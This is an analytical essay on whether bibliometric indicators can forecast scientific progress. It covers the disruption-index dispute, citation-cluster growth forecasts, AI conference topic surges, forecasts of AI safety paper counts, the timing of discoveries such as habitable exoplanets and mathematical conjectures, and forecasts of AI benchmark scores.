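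A citation threshold that identified important papers when a field was small may miss equally important ones once the field is large. The field's beliefs could also change more slowly while the number of papers grows rapidly, the opposite of what one would expect from the count alone.

### The dispute over disruption

A related claim, that papers and patents have become much less likely to break with earlier work, attracted far more attention. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made it in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the first version of a paper they published in *Nature* in 2023. They analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that the average score on their measure of disruption fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010.

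The measure is called the CD index, for consolidation and disruption. It assumes that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so that later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on. Let F be the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. Then:

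CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If ten later papers cite only the new paper, five cite both it and its references, and five cite only the references, the score is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25. Scores run from −1 for pure consolidation to 1 for pure disruption. Park and colleagues counted citations over the five years after publication.

A paper with no recorded references has B and R of zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers with that score out of a chart in the original study, although the analysis included them. In another database, SciSciNet, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. Such entries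 become less common over time as record-keeping improves, which lowers the average score. When Holst and colleagues accounted for papers without references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

Park and his co-authors replied that most of these errors were in the critics' data. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), they estimated that a fifth of the SciSciNet sample they could match to another database consisted of non-research items, including editorials, obituaries and children's books, which had no references to record. They also looked for the 100 papers in Web of Science, the source for their own study. They found 48, of which 45 had their references properly recorded. This is a strong reply because it shows that the 93% error rate does not carry over to the original data.

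They then reran their own analysis with the critics' adjustment for papers without references and still found a decline of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They consider this large because it is nearly the gap between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a paper by a Nobel laureate (0.131). But the average is sensitive to papers with a perfect score, which make up 4.3% of their Web of Science data and alone add 0.043 to the mean.

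*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, said that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the errors are corrected, while INSEAD, Park's business school, said that the decline remains large under the critics' own model. The published critique has a milder title than the preprint, saying that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, observed that the exchange had not settled the matter, partly because the Web of Science licence prevented Park and colleagues from sharing their data. By late October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, still described the dispute as not fully resolved but saw signs of a possible compromise.

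One compromise would be that the decline is real but much smaller than first reported. Even a much smaller effect can be statistically significant in a sample of 22 million papers. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compiles 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors, and many of the studies use the same few databases, so they aren't 105 independent confirmations. Among these studies, the better evidence doesn't use citations. For example, an analysis of the text of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

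The inventory also contains conflicting results for AI. One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents had become less so over two decades. The disruption index is a poor tool for forecasting because it needs five years of later citations. A more relevant finding comes from a study of 41 million papers, which reported that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the absolute number of highly disruptive ones stayed stable. If that is correct, decades of growth in publication brought no increase in major breaks with earlier work.

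### From citations to the date of a result

All of this work treats every citation as the same kind of event, although people cite for many reasons. Ke (2012), in *A Fitness Model for Scholarly Impact Analysis*, calls citation frequency a basic indicator of use and usefulness, but repeats an old warning that it also depends on many things other than scientific merit. A researcher may cite a paper because she used its method, owes its author credit, thinks it is wrong, or sees everyone else working on the topic cite it. People refuting a failed claim, such as cold fusion, can add to its citations. The NIH model probably works as well as it does because it considers who is citing, which recovers some of the information that a plain count discards.

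Two recent studies apply this approach to whole topics and link it to results. In *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, Arabi and Hutchins (2026) divided the biomedical literature into citation clusters and tracked each one over time. They used citation activity, the content of papers and the movement of scientists into new topics to identify topics that would produce the pivotal studies behind 99 FDA-approved drugs. The model flagged 80% of the drugs in advance and 65% at least eight years before approval, usually before phase 2 trials began. Its F1 score was 0.84.

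This is an important improvement on the growth curves. An F1 score requires a count of false alarms, so the test must have included topics that did not lead to one of these drugs. The earlier studies of drug targets had no such topics. But this is still a backtest, and the score depends on how many unsuccessful topics were in the comparison. The forecast also covers only whether a topic will yield an approved drug, not the year of approval, though a warning eight or more years ahead is useful to a funder.

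*Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025), the other study, covers breakthroughs in general and reports a pattern in citation networks that appears up to twelve years before one. Kris Willis, a co-author and former NIH official, explains the method in *Making Our Own Luck*. The team sorted about 18 million papers into roughly 50,000 topics and studied 21 famous breakthroughs as they looked before they won major prizes. Each began with a burst of papers on a new topic. Some of the papers were drawn in from other topics, and many of the papers in the burst quickly became influential. The team then searched the years 1994 to 1997 for the same pattern, found 18 cases, and traced 17 of them forward to a breakthrough.

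A precision of 94% would be extraordinary for such a rare event, but the team decided what counted as a breakthrough after the fact. Willis admits that the concept is "fuzzy". The successes include the sequencing of the human genome, which was already a large public project by then, and a set of questionnaires on the quality of life of people with HIV, for which the team found no significant recognition. The apparent false alarm was the class of painkillers that includes Vioxx, a topic scientists had also flocked to. Vioxx's manufacturer withdrew the drug after researchers linked it to serious heart problems.

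The timing is also less impressive in some cases than the average lead of five years suggests. Willis writes that the signal for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, appeared in the data for 1996, 14 years before the discovery won a Lasker Award. But researchers had already identified the gene in 1994 and shown what the hormone did in 1995.

NIH says that its tool detects topics likely to produce a breakthrough within two to twelve years, a range too wide to date the breakthrough. Willis proposes an experiment that could test the method on future events. A funder would take the 30 or so topics flagged between 2018 and 2023, give strong support to a random half for ten years, and compare the two groups after five and ten years. The experiment is meant to test whether extra money produces more breakthroughs, but the other half would also show how often flagged topics produce breakthroughs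 when nobody acts on the signal.

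## Forecasting which research topics will grow

Bibliometric indicators have their best record in forecasting whether a topic will attract more papers, although they have done worse in live use than in published tests. These forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of breakthroughs, because a forecaster can count papers in a database but has to decide what qualifies as a breakthrough.

### The targets of the FUSE programme

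FUSE, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2011, was originally meant to do more than count papers. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* describes a system that would process the full text of papers and patents in English and at least two other languages. It would group related documents into technical areas and nominate those where a new capability was emerging, with supporting evidence. IARPA awarded contracts to teams led by BAE Systems, Columbia University and Raytheon BBN.

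Murdick (2010), in *FUSE Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, told prospective bidders that the software should assess every technical area within 24 hours. Analysts at the time took months to assess one. Experts would then judge whether each of the areas the software ranked highest deserved priority for review. The target was for them to approve more than 60% of these areas after almost three years of work and more than 80% after four.

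Those targets depended on expert opinion, and the programme later tried other measures, such as how often authors went on to use a technical term. Klavans and colleagues describe several problems with the scoring. Growth rates fluctuated widely when counts were small, since a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled. Results also depended on the threshold the researchers chose for calling a topic "emerging", and information about the future leaked into the training data.

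The programme eventually adopted the storm forecasters' standard, a precision of one in three and a recall of one half (a critical success index of 25%). This is much lower than 80%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because an expert can find a topic worth reading about even if it never grows.

### From citation clusters to a growth score

Klavans and colleagues built two maps of the literature in Scopus, one from papers published up to 2012 and the other from papers up to 2018. An algorithm divided each map into citation clusters, which they call research communities, following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn thought that scientists organise themselves around shared problems in groups of perhaps a hundred. The researchers added each new paper to the community it cited most often.

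A community has exceptional growth if its share of all papers rises by at least 8% a year, measured from its past peak to three years after the forecast. Starting from the peak prevents a community from qualifying just by recovering from a bad year. The whole literature grows by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in share means about 10% growth in papers, or a third more papers after three years. Only 3.8% of communities with at least 20 papers in 2014 met this threshold.

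The researchers tested ten indicators and kept four:

Score = 0.473 × youth of papers + 0.292 × stage + 0.113 × papers in top journals + 0.100 × change in youth of references

Each indicator enters the formula as a number of standard deviations from the average. The youth of papers is the average of 1/(1 + age) over the community's papers from the past ten years. Stage is 1/(1 + years since the community's share peaked), so it equals 1 for a community at its peak today and 0.5 for one that peaked last year. The third indicator counts papers in 250 leading journals. The last shows whether authors have started citing more recent work than usual for their community, which might happen when an old field makes a new discovery. Including a community's size barely improved the forecast.

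The two largest weights both belong to measures of recent momentum. Here is what happened to communities with at least 20 papers in 2013, grouped by how long ago they had peaked:

| Years since peak | Communities | Had exceptional growth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,397 | 967 | 17.9% |
| 1 | 2,379 | 159 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1,814 | 29 | 1.6% |
| 3 or more | 17,712 | 22 | 0.1% |

An analyst who flagged every community that was at its peak would have caught 82% of the growing ones, with a precision of 18% and a critical success index of 17%. The full score is worth its extra complexity only if it beats this simple rule.

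In the main test, which used the older map and data up to 2014, it met the FUSE targets in six of nine broad fields: biochemistry, computing, applied physics, medicine, engineering and basic physics. Basic physics only just qualified, with five of its ten growing communities flagged. Across all nine fields, about 35% of flags were correct and the flags covered about 53% of the communities that grew, giving a critical success index of 27%.

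Computing did better, with a precision of 43% and a recall of 65% against a base rate of 5.3%. The study's best-known claim, that 10 of 11 computing disciplines met the targets, comes from the newer map, whose clusters drew on citations made after the forecast date. On the older map, which did not have this problem, nine of 11 met them. Four of the 11 had only five or six growing communities each, so one or two lucky predictions could decide whether they met the targets. The result for computer vision and language, the discipline closest to modern AI, is more reliable. Of its 522 communities, 43 grew exceptionally, and the score identified 77% of them with a precision of 51%.

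Eight of the ten computing communities with the highest scores in 2014 went on to grow exceptionally. They included the internet of things, whose share of papers rose by 55% a year, and software-defined networks, whose share rose by 46% a year. No deep learning topic made the top ten, even though a neural network had won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin two years earlier. Some deep learning topics may have been flagged lower down the list.

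### How strict the test was

The researchers set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew, which nobody making a real forecast would know. This choice also means that recall is always one and a half times precision, so a field that met one FUSE target automatically met the other. In effect, the only test was whether half of the growing communities were flagged.

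They also estimated the four weights from forecasts made in 2013 and 2014, the only years on either map that had known outcomes and no leaked citations. The main results for 2014 therefore come from data that helped set the weights. With only four weights and more than 160,000 observations, overfitting is unlikely to have inflated the score much. But the test can't show whether the same weights would have worked in later years.

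The restriction to communities with at least 20 papers a year matters more for a young field. When the researchers included smaller communities, neither map reached 25% in any year. They argue that users have little interest in such small communities, which are often unstable products of the algorithm. Excluding them is reasonable for an intelligence agency monitoring all of science, but a funder of AI safety research may want to find an agenda while it still consists of a dozen papers. The older map would have missed any topic that emerged after 2012 anyway, because the researchers added later papers to existing communities and never created new ones.

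### From published test to working tool

In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) applied the same weights to a larger and messier collection of 105 million documents, including many from a Chinese database. They backtested the forecasts over three periods between 2014 and 2019. The critical success index averaged 17% overall, well short of the FUSE target, and 19% for AI clusters.

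The clustering algorithm starts from a random seed, so Rahkovsky and colleagues repeated the clustering nine times for each period. The index hardly changed for science as a whole, but for AI clusters it ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the algorithm divided the AI papers differently each time. Measured skill at forecasting AI topics can therefore depend heavily on the random seed.

They also made a forecast for May 2020 to May 2023, flagging 161 of 600 large AI clusters. Among the clusters on general AI, as opposed to vision, language or robotics, interpretable machine learning ranked first. Bias and fairness ranked fourth.

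The method's inventors revised it in *An improved practical approach to forecasting exceptional growth in research* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022). They kept the 8% threshold but tested 81 indicators instead of ten, and added a four-year forecast to the three-year one. Their released data cover 20,747 clusters with a forecast year of 2016, so this too was a backtest, with all outcomes known before publication. Testing so many indicators makes it more likely that some will perform well by chance, so it is more important to check the results on later years.

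The version that ETO deployed had a precision of about 10% in live use, down from 35% in the original test and hardly better than the base rate. ETO does not explain the fall. One likely cause is the larger database, on which Rahkovsky and colleagues had already seen a drop, and the pandemic's disruption of publishing could be another.

ETO replaced the four-indicator formula with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and reports a large gain in predictive power. It measured the gain by training the network on 80% of the clusters and testing it on the other 20%, with both groups drawn from the same forecast years, 2015 to 2022. The test shows that the network can recognise growth in clusters it has not seen, but not that patterns from those years will hold afterwards, as the old formula's did not. The network's forecasts from data up to the end of 2025 cover 2026 to 2028,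 so a proper check is still two years away. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the tool currently flags about 5% of clusters and still assigns new papers to existing clusters between occasional redrawings of the whole map.

### A warning rule for AI conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban used a narrower and cleaner dataset, the 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted from 2017 to 2025. They argue that AI topics often stay marginal for years and then surge. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their extracted keywords until 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, grew more steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

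Their rule flags a topic as likely to surge if it meets four criteria:

- it first reached three papers a year within the past three years
- its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years
- it has appeared at three or more of the five conferences
- it has between 5 and 300 papers a year

They applied the rule to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. A topic counted as surging if its paper count in any year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times its 2022 count.

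| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

The rule picked 71 of the 223 topics, and 19 of those surged, a precision of 27%. Thirty topics surged in all, so the base rate was 13.5% and recall was 19/30, or 63%. Picking 71 topics at random would have caught nine or ten of the surges, so 19 is unlikely to be luck. The critical success index was 19/82, or 23%, just below the FUSE target. Khanbayov and Kurban compared the rule only with the base rate. They didn't test whether it beats the obvious simple alternative, a list of the topics that grew fastest in the previous year.

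Tripling is also less impressive than it sounds, because the whole field was growing. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept its share would have grown 2.3-fold, and a topic that tripled had to increase its share by about 32%. Khanbayov and Kurban are therefore wrong to say that a relative threshold avoids dependence on the field's growth. Klavans and colleagues set a similar threshold, an increase of 26% over three years. Two of the false alarms, federated learning and causal inference, reached 2.5 times their 2022 counts, so their shares also rose slightly.

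Interpretability was one of the 11 misses. Its count rose 4.4-fold, but the term was already in use at these conferences before 2020, so it failed the first criterion. The citation-cluster method, which has no age criterion, had ranked interpretable machine learning first on its list for general AI two years earlier. Khanbayov and Kurban's rule flags mechanistic interpretability in the 2025 data because that keyword is newer. Much of this work continues older interpretability research, so whether the rule flags it depends partly on what researchers call it.

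Near-duplicate keywords can also distort the count of successes. Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking of topics lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, and does the same for diffusion models. In the 2025 data, "agent", "agents", "LLM agents" and "multi-agent system" all pass the rule. If the 223 topics in the backtest included near-duplicates like these, a single surge could have counted as several hits or several misses.

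The test data had also been partly seen in advance, since the surges that inspired the criteria included large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting. Someone limited to data from 2021 could not have learned from those cases that surges tend to begin with a new keyword spreading quickly across conferences. The paper acknowledges, in its advice to researchers choosing a topic, that the criteria "were tuned on those same cases".

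The effect on the score is hard to estimate. At most a few of the 30 surges could have come directly from the motivating cases, and 3D Gaussian splatting had too few papers in 2022 to enter the test. But someone who knew how AI research had developed since 2021 would also have had a good idea of what kind of topic had grown. The precision of 27% therefore probably overstates future performance somewhat. The 126 topics that met all four criteria in 2025 will provide the real test. If the precision holds, about 34 of them will surge.

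The requirement of ten papers in 2022 also excludes surges in techniques that nobody had invented by the forecast date. No rule could predict these surges from the literature. AI changes quickly, so some of the largest topics three years from now may be techniques that don't exist yet.

### Forecasts of AI safety papers

Forecasters have also predicted the size of the AI safety literature directly. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, posted several versions of the question *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, all about arXiv papers. Three have resolved, including a one-year version opened in January 2021 and a two-year version opened a month later.

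| Period | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to June 2021 | 84 | 287 | 260 | 10% too high |
| January 2021 to January 2022 | 39 | 583 | 560 | 4% too high |
| February 2021 to February 2023 | 31 | 1,464 | 1,211 | 21% too high |

These forecasts are good by the standards of this subject, especially the second. The outcome also fell within the middle half of the predicted range for both of the longer periods, though only narrowly for the two-year question (1,184 to 1,763). The one-year and two-year questions each stayed open until two months into the period they covered, which helped forecasters somewhat.

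The three results cover heavily overlapping periods, so they shouldn't count as separate successes or overestimates. A slow spring in 2021, for example, would have lowered all three outcomes.

The largest error arose because the forecasters expected growth to speed up. They would have done better to assume no growth and double their forecast from the one-year question, which would have given 1,167 papers for two years, within 4% of the outcome. Funders would most want to know about surges, but here the crowd predicted one that did not happen.

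The total that the forecasters were predicting is also an imprecise measure of AI safety research, so a forecaster could predict it perfectly without knowing how many of the papers concern AI safety. It combines AI safety with interpretability and explainability, and much explainability research, such as work on telling customers why a bank's model refused them a loan, has little to do with safety in the sense used here. The total also depends on how someone searches for the papers, since a search of abstracts will find many that a search of titles would miss. It can also change when authors change their vocabulary but not their research.

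A longer version of the question, which Metaculus opened in December 2020, covers 2021 through 2026 and is due to resolve on 31 December 2026. The last estimate was 7,121 papers. Since the first two years produced 1,211, the remaining four would have to average almost 1,500 a year to reach that total, well over twice the pace of 2021. Even an accurate estimate would be weak evidence of an ability to forecast six years ahead, because the site accepted predictions until February 2025. By then more than four of the six years had passed, and anyone could have counted most of the papers.

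### Why growth is easier to forecast than results

Once laboratories have hired people, won grants and recruited doctoral students to work on a topic, they will publish papers on it for several years, largely regardless of what they discover. Klavans and colleagues found that the most obvious indicators, those based on publication trends, worked best. They expect their approach to be most effective three to four years ahead, because publication delays interfere with forecasts of less than two years and the structure of research changes too much beyond five.

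Momentum is a poor predictor of when growth will stop. Klavans and colleagues admit they have no indicator of when researchers will stop joining a community or start to leave it. Most of the false alarms in the AI conference data were topics that were growing quickly in 2022 and then levelled off.

A topic can grow as forecast even if its work is of doubtful value. One of the eight computing topics correctly flagged for growth was nature-inspired optimization, whose share of papers rose by 18% a year. The field produces search algorithms modelled on the behaviour of wolves, bats, fireflies and other animals, and critics say many of them are old methods under new names. The forecast was scored only on growth in papers, so this criticism did not count against it.

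In AI safety, growth forecasts could help a conference estimate how many reviewers it will need, or help a funder see which topics will probably attract researchers without its support. They are much less useful for predicting which topics will succeed. A forecast that interpretability papers will multiply could prove correct because the methods work and others adopt them, or because the methods keep failing and the problem remains open.

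## Forecasting when a result will arrive

Researchers have rarely used data about research to predict when a particular discovery will come. The few who have tried mostly used measures other than paper counts, such as the quality of the best discoveries so far or how long earlier problems took to solve.

### The first habitable planet

Arbesman and Laughlin (2010), in *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet*, forecast that astronomers would announce such a planet, with a mass similar to Earth's, in early May 2011. They used data on 370 planets outside the solar system to track how Earth-like the best discoveries were becoming. This is more like following the top score on a benchmark than using a bibliometric indicator, because they did not count papers.

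They gave each planet a habitability score between 0 and 1 by multiplying three parts, so a planet needed high values on all three to score well. One part was close to 1 if the planet's mass was near Earth's. The other two were close to 1 if the temperature would allow liquid water, and they used two different measures of the planet's distance from its star because orbits are not perfect circles. Each part dropped steeply outside the acceptable range, so most planets scored almost exactly 0.

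A single high-scoring planet is enough to reach the milestone, so Arbesman and Laughlin kept only the highest score from each year's discoveries. They call this series of yearly maximums the upper envelope. They fitted an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1 to the series, and their forecast was the date when the curve came very close to 1.

The answer depended on which planets astronomers happened to have found. To measure this, Arbesman and Laughlin used a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on many random variations of the same data. In each run, they drew 370 planets at random from their list, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted a new curve. Astronomers had found most of the planets from the slight wobble a planet causes in its star, which gives only a minimum mass unless they know the tilt of the orbit. Each run therefore also varied these planets' masses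 by assigning their orbits random tilts.

The median date over 10,000 successful bootstrap runs was early May 2011, but a quarter of the runs gave a date later than 2020, and one in twenty gave a date later than 2264. Arbesman and Laughlin still considered an error of a month in either direction reasonable, because small changes to the target score had moved the date by only about that much. Those changes tested only one choice in the method, and the spread of the bootstrap dates shows that the data left the date very uncertain.

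The data provided little information because no known planet was close to the target. The highest-scoring one, Gliese 581 d, had a low score, and Arbesman and Laughlin thought it was probably more like Uranus or Neptune than Earth. The curve had to rise most of the way from 0 to 1 in under a year, with no planets in that range to constrain it.

At first the forecast seemed too cautious. On 29 September 2010, a team led by Steven Vogt announced Gliese 581 g, a planet with three to four times Earth's mass, at the right distance from its star for liquid water. Physics Today's *First alien planet that could support life discovered 20 light-years from Earth* (2010) noted that the discovery came "on the heels of" the prediction, although the forecast did not appear in a journal until five days after the announcement.

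Within two weeks, a team in Geneva reported that it could not find the planet in its own measurements. Robertson, Mahadevan and colleagues (2014), in *Stellar Activity Masquerading as Planets in the Habitable Zone*, later traced the signal to the star. Magnetic activity on a star's surface can alter its light in a way that looks like a wobble. This star rotates about once every 130 days, and the supposed planets d and g had orbits of roughly half and a quarter of that. When the researchers corrected for the activity, the signals of planets c and e became stronger, while d's became insignificant and g's vanished. Some astronomers disputed their statistics, but Hatzes (2015), in *Periodic Halpha variations in GL 581*, found further evidence that d's signal came from stellar activity.

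So the planet that seemed to confirm the forecast did not exist, and neither, probably, did the best planet in the data behind it.

Later candidates make the forecast hard to score. HD 85512 b (announced in 2011) and HD 40307 g (2012) were promising but several times heavier than Earth. Kepler-186f (2014) is about Earth's size, but nobody has measured its mass. Proxima Centauri b (2016) orbits in its star's habitable zone and has a minimum mass close to Earth's. If Proxima Centauri b counts, the headline date was about five years too early, although the bootstrap range included a delay of that length.

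Arbesman and Laughlin acknowledged that they had ignored advances in technology. They also knew that NASA's Kepler space telescope team was withholding 400 of its most promising candidate planets until February 2011, though they expected these to be too hot to be habitable. Anyone forecasting AI safety results from published papers has the same problem, because they can't see companies' unpublished research.

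### The predicted end of deep learning

Hao (2019) made a looser forecast in the *MIT Technology Review* article *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. Hao suggested that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, might soon start to decline. Hao and colleagues downloaded the abstract of every paper in the AI section of arXiv up to November 2018 and tracked which words became more or less common.

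They found that words associated with hand-written rules, such as "logic" and "constraint", had given way to words associated with machine learning. Neural networks had then overtaken rival methods, especially after a neural network won the 2012 image recognition contest, and reinforcement learning had grown in the last few years.

The prediction came from a longer history, in which Hao listed a dominant technique for each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that the 2020s should be no different.

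The forecast had no firm deadline, so in principle it could still come true by 2030, but so far it has been badly wrong. Deep learning is much more dominant now than it was in 2019, and the large language models behind today's leading AI systems are all deep neural networks.

The word counts did not support the forecast. Mentions of neural networks were still rising when the data ended, so a simple trend line would have got the direction right. The cycle of decades came mostly from years before the data begin in 1993. It also fits poorly with the years the data do cover, since Hao describes the 1990s and 2000s as a time of "steady competition" between methods. Six decades are very few cases for inferring a cycle, especially when the same technique accounts for two of them.

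Hao also gave no specific reason why deep learning would fail. Knowledge-based systems declined because they needed far too many rules to do anything useful. A forecaster would have had to identify a comparable obstacle for neural networks and explain why researchers would not overcome it. New techniques kept replacing old ones after 2019, but mostly within deep learning, where the transformer, the design behind large language models, displaced earlier kinds of network.

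Even the trend in reinforcement learning was less informative than it looked. Reinforcement learning's share of papers at the five AI conferences rose only from 5.6% in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025, by Khanbayov and Kurban's counts.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics looks better suited to forecasting dates because a conjecture usually has a known year when it was stated and, if it has been resolved, a known year when it was proved or disproved. Arbesman also tried this in a 2010 *New Scientist* article with Rachel Courtland. He used the time mathematicians had taken to solve 18 famous problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

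Readers objected that the 18 problems included only solved ones. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) therefore also included open problems. It used 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 solved and 84 open.

Their work shows how misleading the solved problems can be on their own. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, so many conjectures are recent, and a recent conjecture can be among the solved ones only if someone solved it quickly. If f(τ) is the true distribution of waiting times, then the distribution among solved conjectures is proportional to:

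e^(−0.02τ) f(τ)

Suppose the true average wait is 100 years and the chance of a solution is the same every year. By this formula, the solved conjectures would have an average wait of only about 33 years.

Hisano and Sornette found that a constant 1% chance per year of a conjecture being solved, which implies an average wait of 100 years, fitted the data about as well as the three other distributions they tried. They could not tell which was best. They also suspected that the Wikipedia list omitted many conjectures solved within a few decades, because conjectures often become famous by remaining unsolved despite many attempts.

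They then estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They say this allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant rate of 1% a year gives the same figure for the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024 (1 − e^(−0.53) = 0.41). By 2012, however, 41 of those years had passed without a solution. At a constant 1% a year, only the remaining 12 years matter, and the chance falls to 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%.

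Nobody had solved the problem by 2024, and Herbst (2026) still calls it the most famous open question in computer science in *167 Years, Then a Week*. That outcome fits the 11% estimate better than the 41% or 50% estimates, but one unsolved problem is weak evidence for choosing between them.

The time a result takes to arrive also varies widely around the average. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960, and the first four had been open for 60, 78, 8 and 24 years. Even someone who knew the exact average could say little about when a particular conjecture would be proved.

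The recorded dates can also be wrong. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without the curator knowing.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

Hisano and Sornette warned that the pace of mathematics was changing too much for firm conclusions. They were referring to gradual growth in the number of mathematicians, but in 2026 the pace changed far more abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than the total for 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

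The older figures agree well with Hisano and Sornette's estimate. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is slightly under one a year, or about 1% of the list annually. That rate would produce about half a solution in six months, so the actual pace was at least 60 times faster.

The count of mentions supplied a list of important problems, but it did not predict which problems AI would solve. Making such a list is a good use for a bibliometric indicator because it makes it harder to choose only the successes. djbinder also checked whether AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

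A single release accounts for much of the wave. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, published 722 papers on 372 of them. The papers fully solved 63% of those 372 problems, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. Counting papers would have given a forecaster no warning, because the papers and the results appeared on the same day.

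Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes an August estimate from OpenAI that finding ten earlier solutions cost about $2,000 in total. The historical rate reflected how many mathematicians there were and how much time they had, but at these prices the number of attempts depends much more on how much computing someone is willing to buy.

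Intermediate results gave little more warning. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is that certain values, called the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on the centre line of a strip. Before October, mathematicians had excluded zeros from only a narrowing sliver of the strip. One of OpenAI's papers excluded them from a quarter of the strip. On 20 November, just over six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, found with the company's AI.

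Someone could have used the October result as an early signal, but few would have thought to list it as a milestone in advance. The mathematician Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said nobody had imagined proving that result without also proving the full hypothesis.

The new pace is no easier to extrapolate than the old one. If AI keeps solving 32 of the top 100 problems every six months, four will be left by December 2027. If it instead keeps solving 32% of the remaining problems every six months, 31 will be left. The data cover only one six-month period, so both assumptions fit equally well. Progress could also slow sharply if AI solved the easiest problems first.

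A similar jump in AI safety would be most likely where researchers can check results easily. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof of this kind. Researchers have no equivalent way to confirm that a method will detect deception in a model nobody has built yet. AI could greatly increase the number of proposed safety methods while testing them remained slow.

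### How well people forecast benchmark scores

Forecasts based on indicators should also be compared with those of informed people. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any system would achieve by the end of June in each of the next four years.

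MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos. The fourth benchmark measures adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Here are the forecasts and results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
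| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges were well calibrated and the four results were independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time.

The MATH forecast was also wrong about later years. Forecasters had predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. A record score cannot fall, so the 50.3% reached in 2022 meant that the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were too low, and it was already close to the forecast for 2025. The timing was partly luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the first forecast closed.

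Small prizes might explain some of the error, since the average participant stood to win about $20 per benchmark per year. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. AI's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

The lack of a track record was probably a bigger problem. MATH was new, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and researchers had tried few methods on it, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend. They could have looked at other new benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That jump would have justified a much wider range for MATH.

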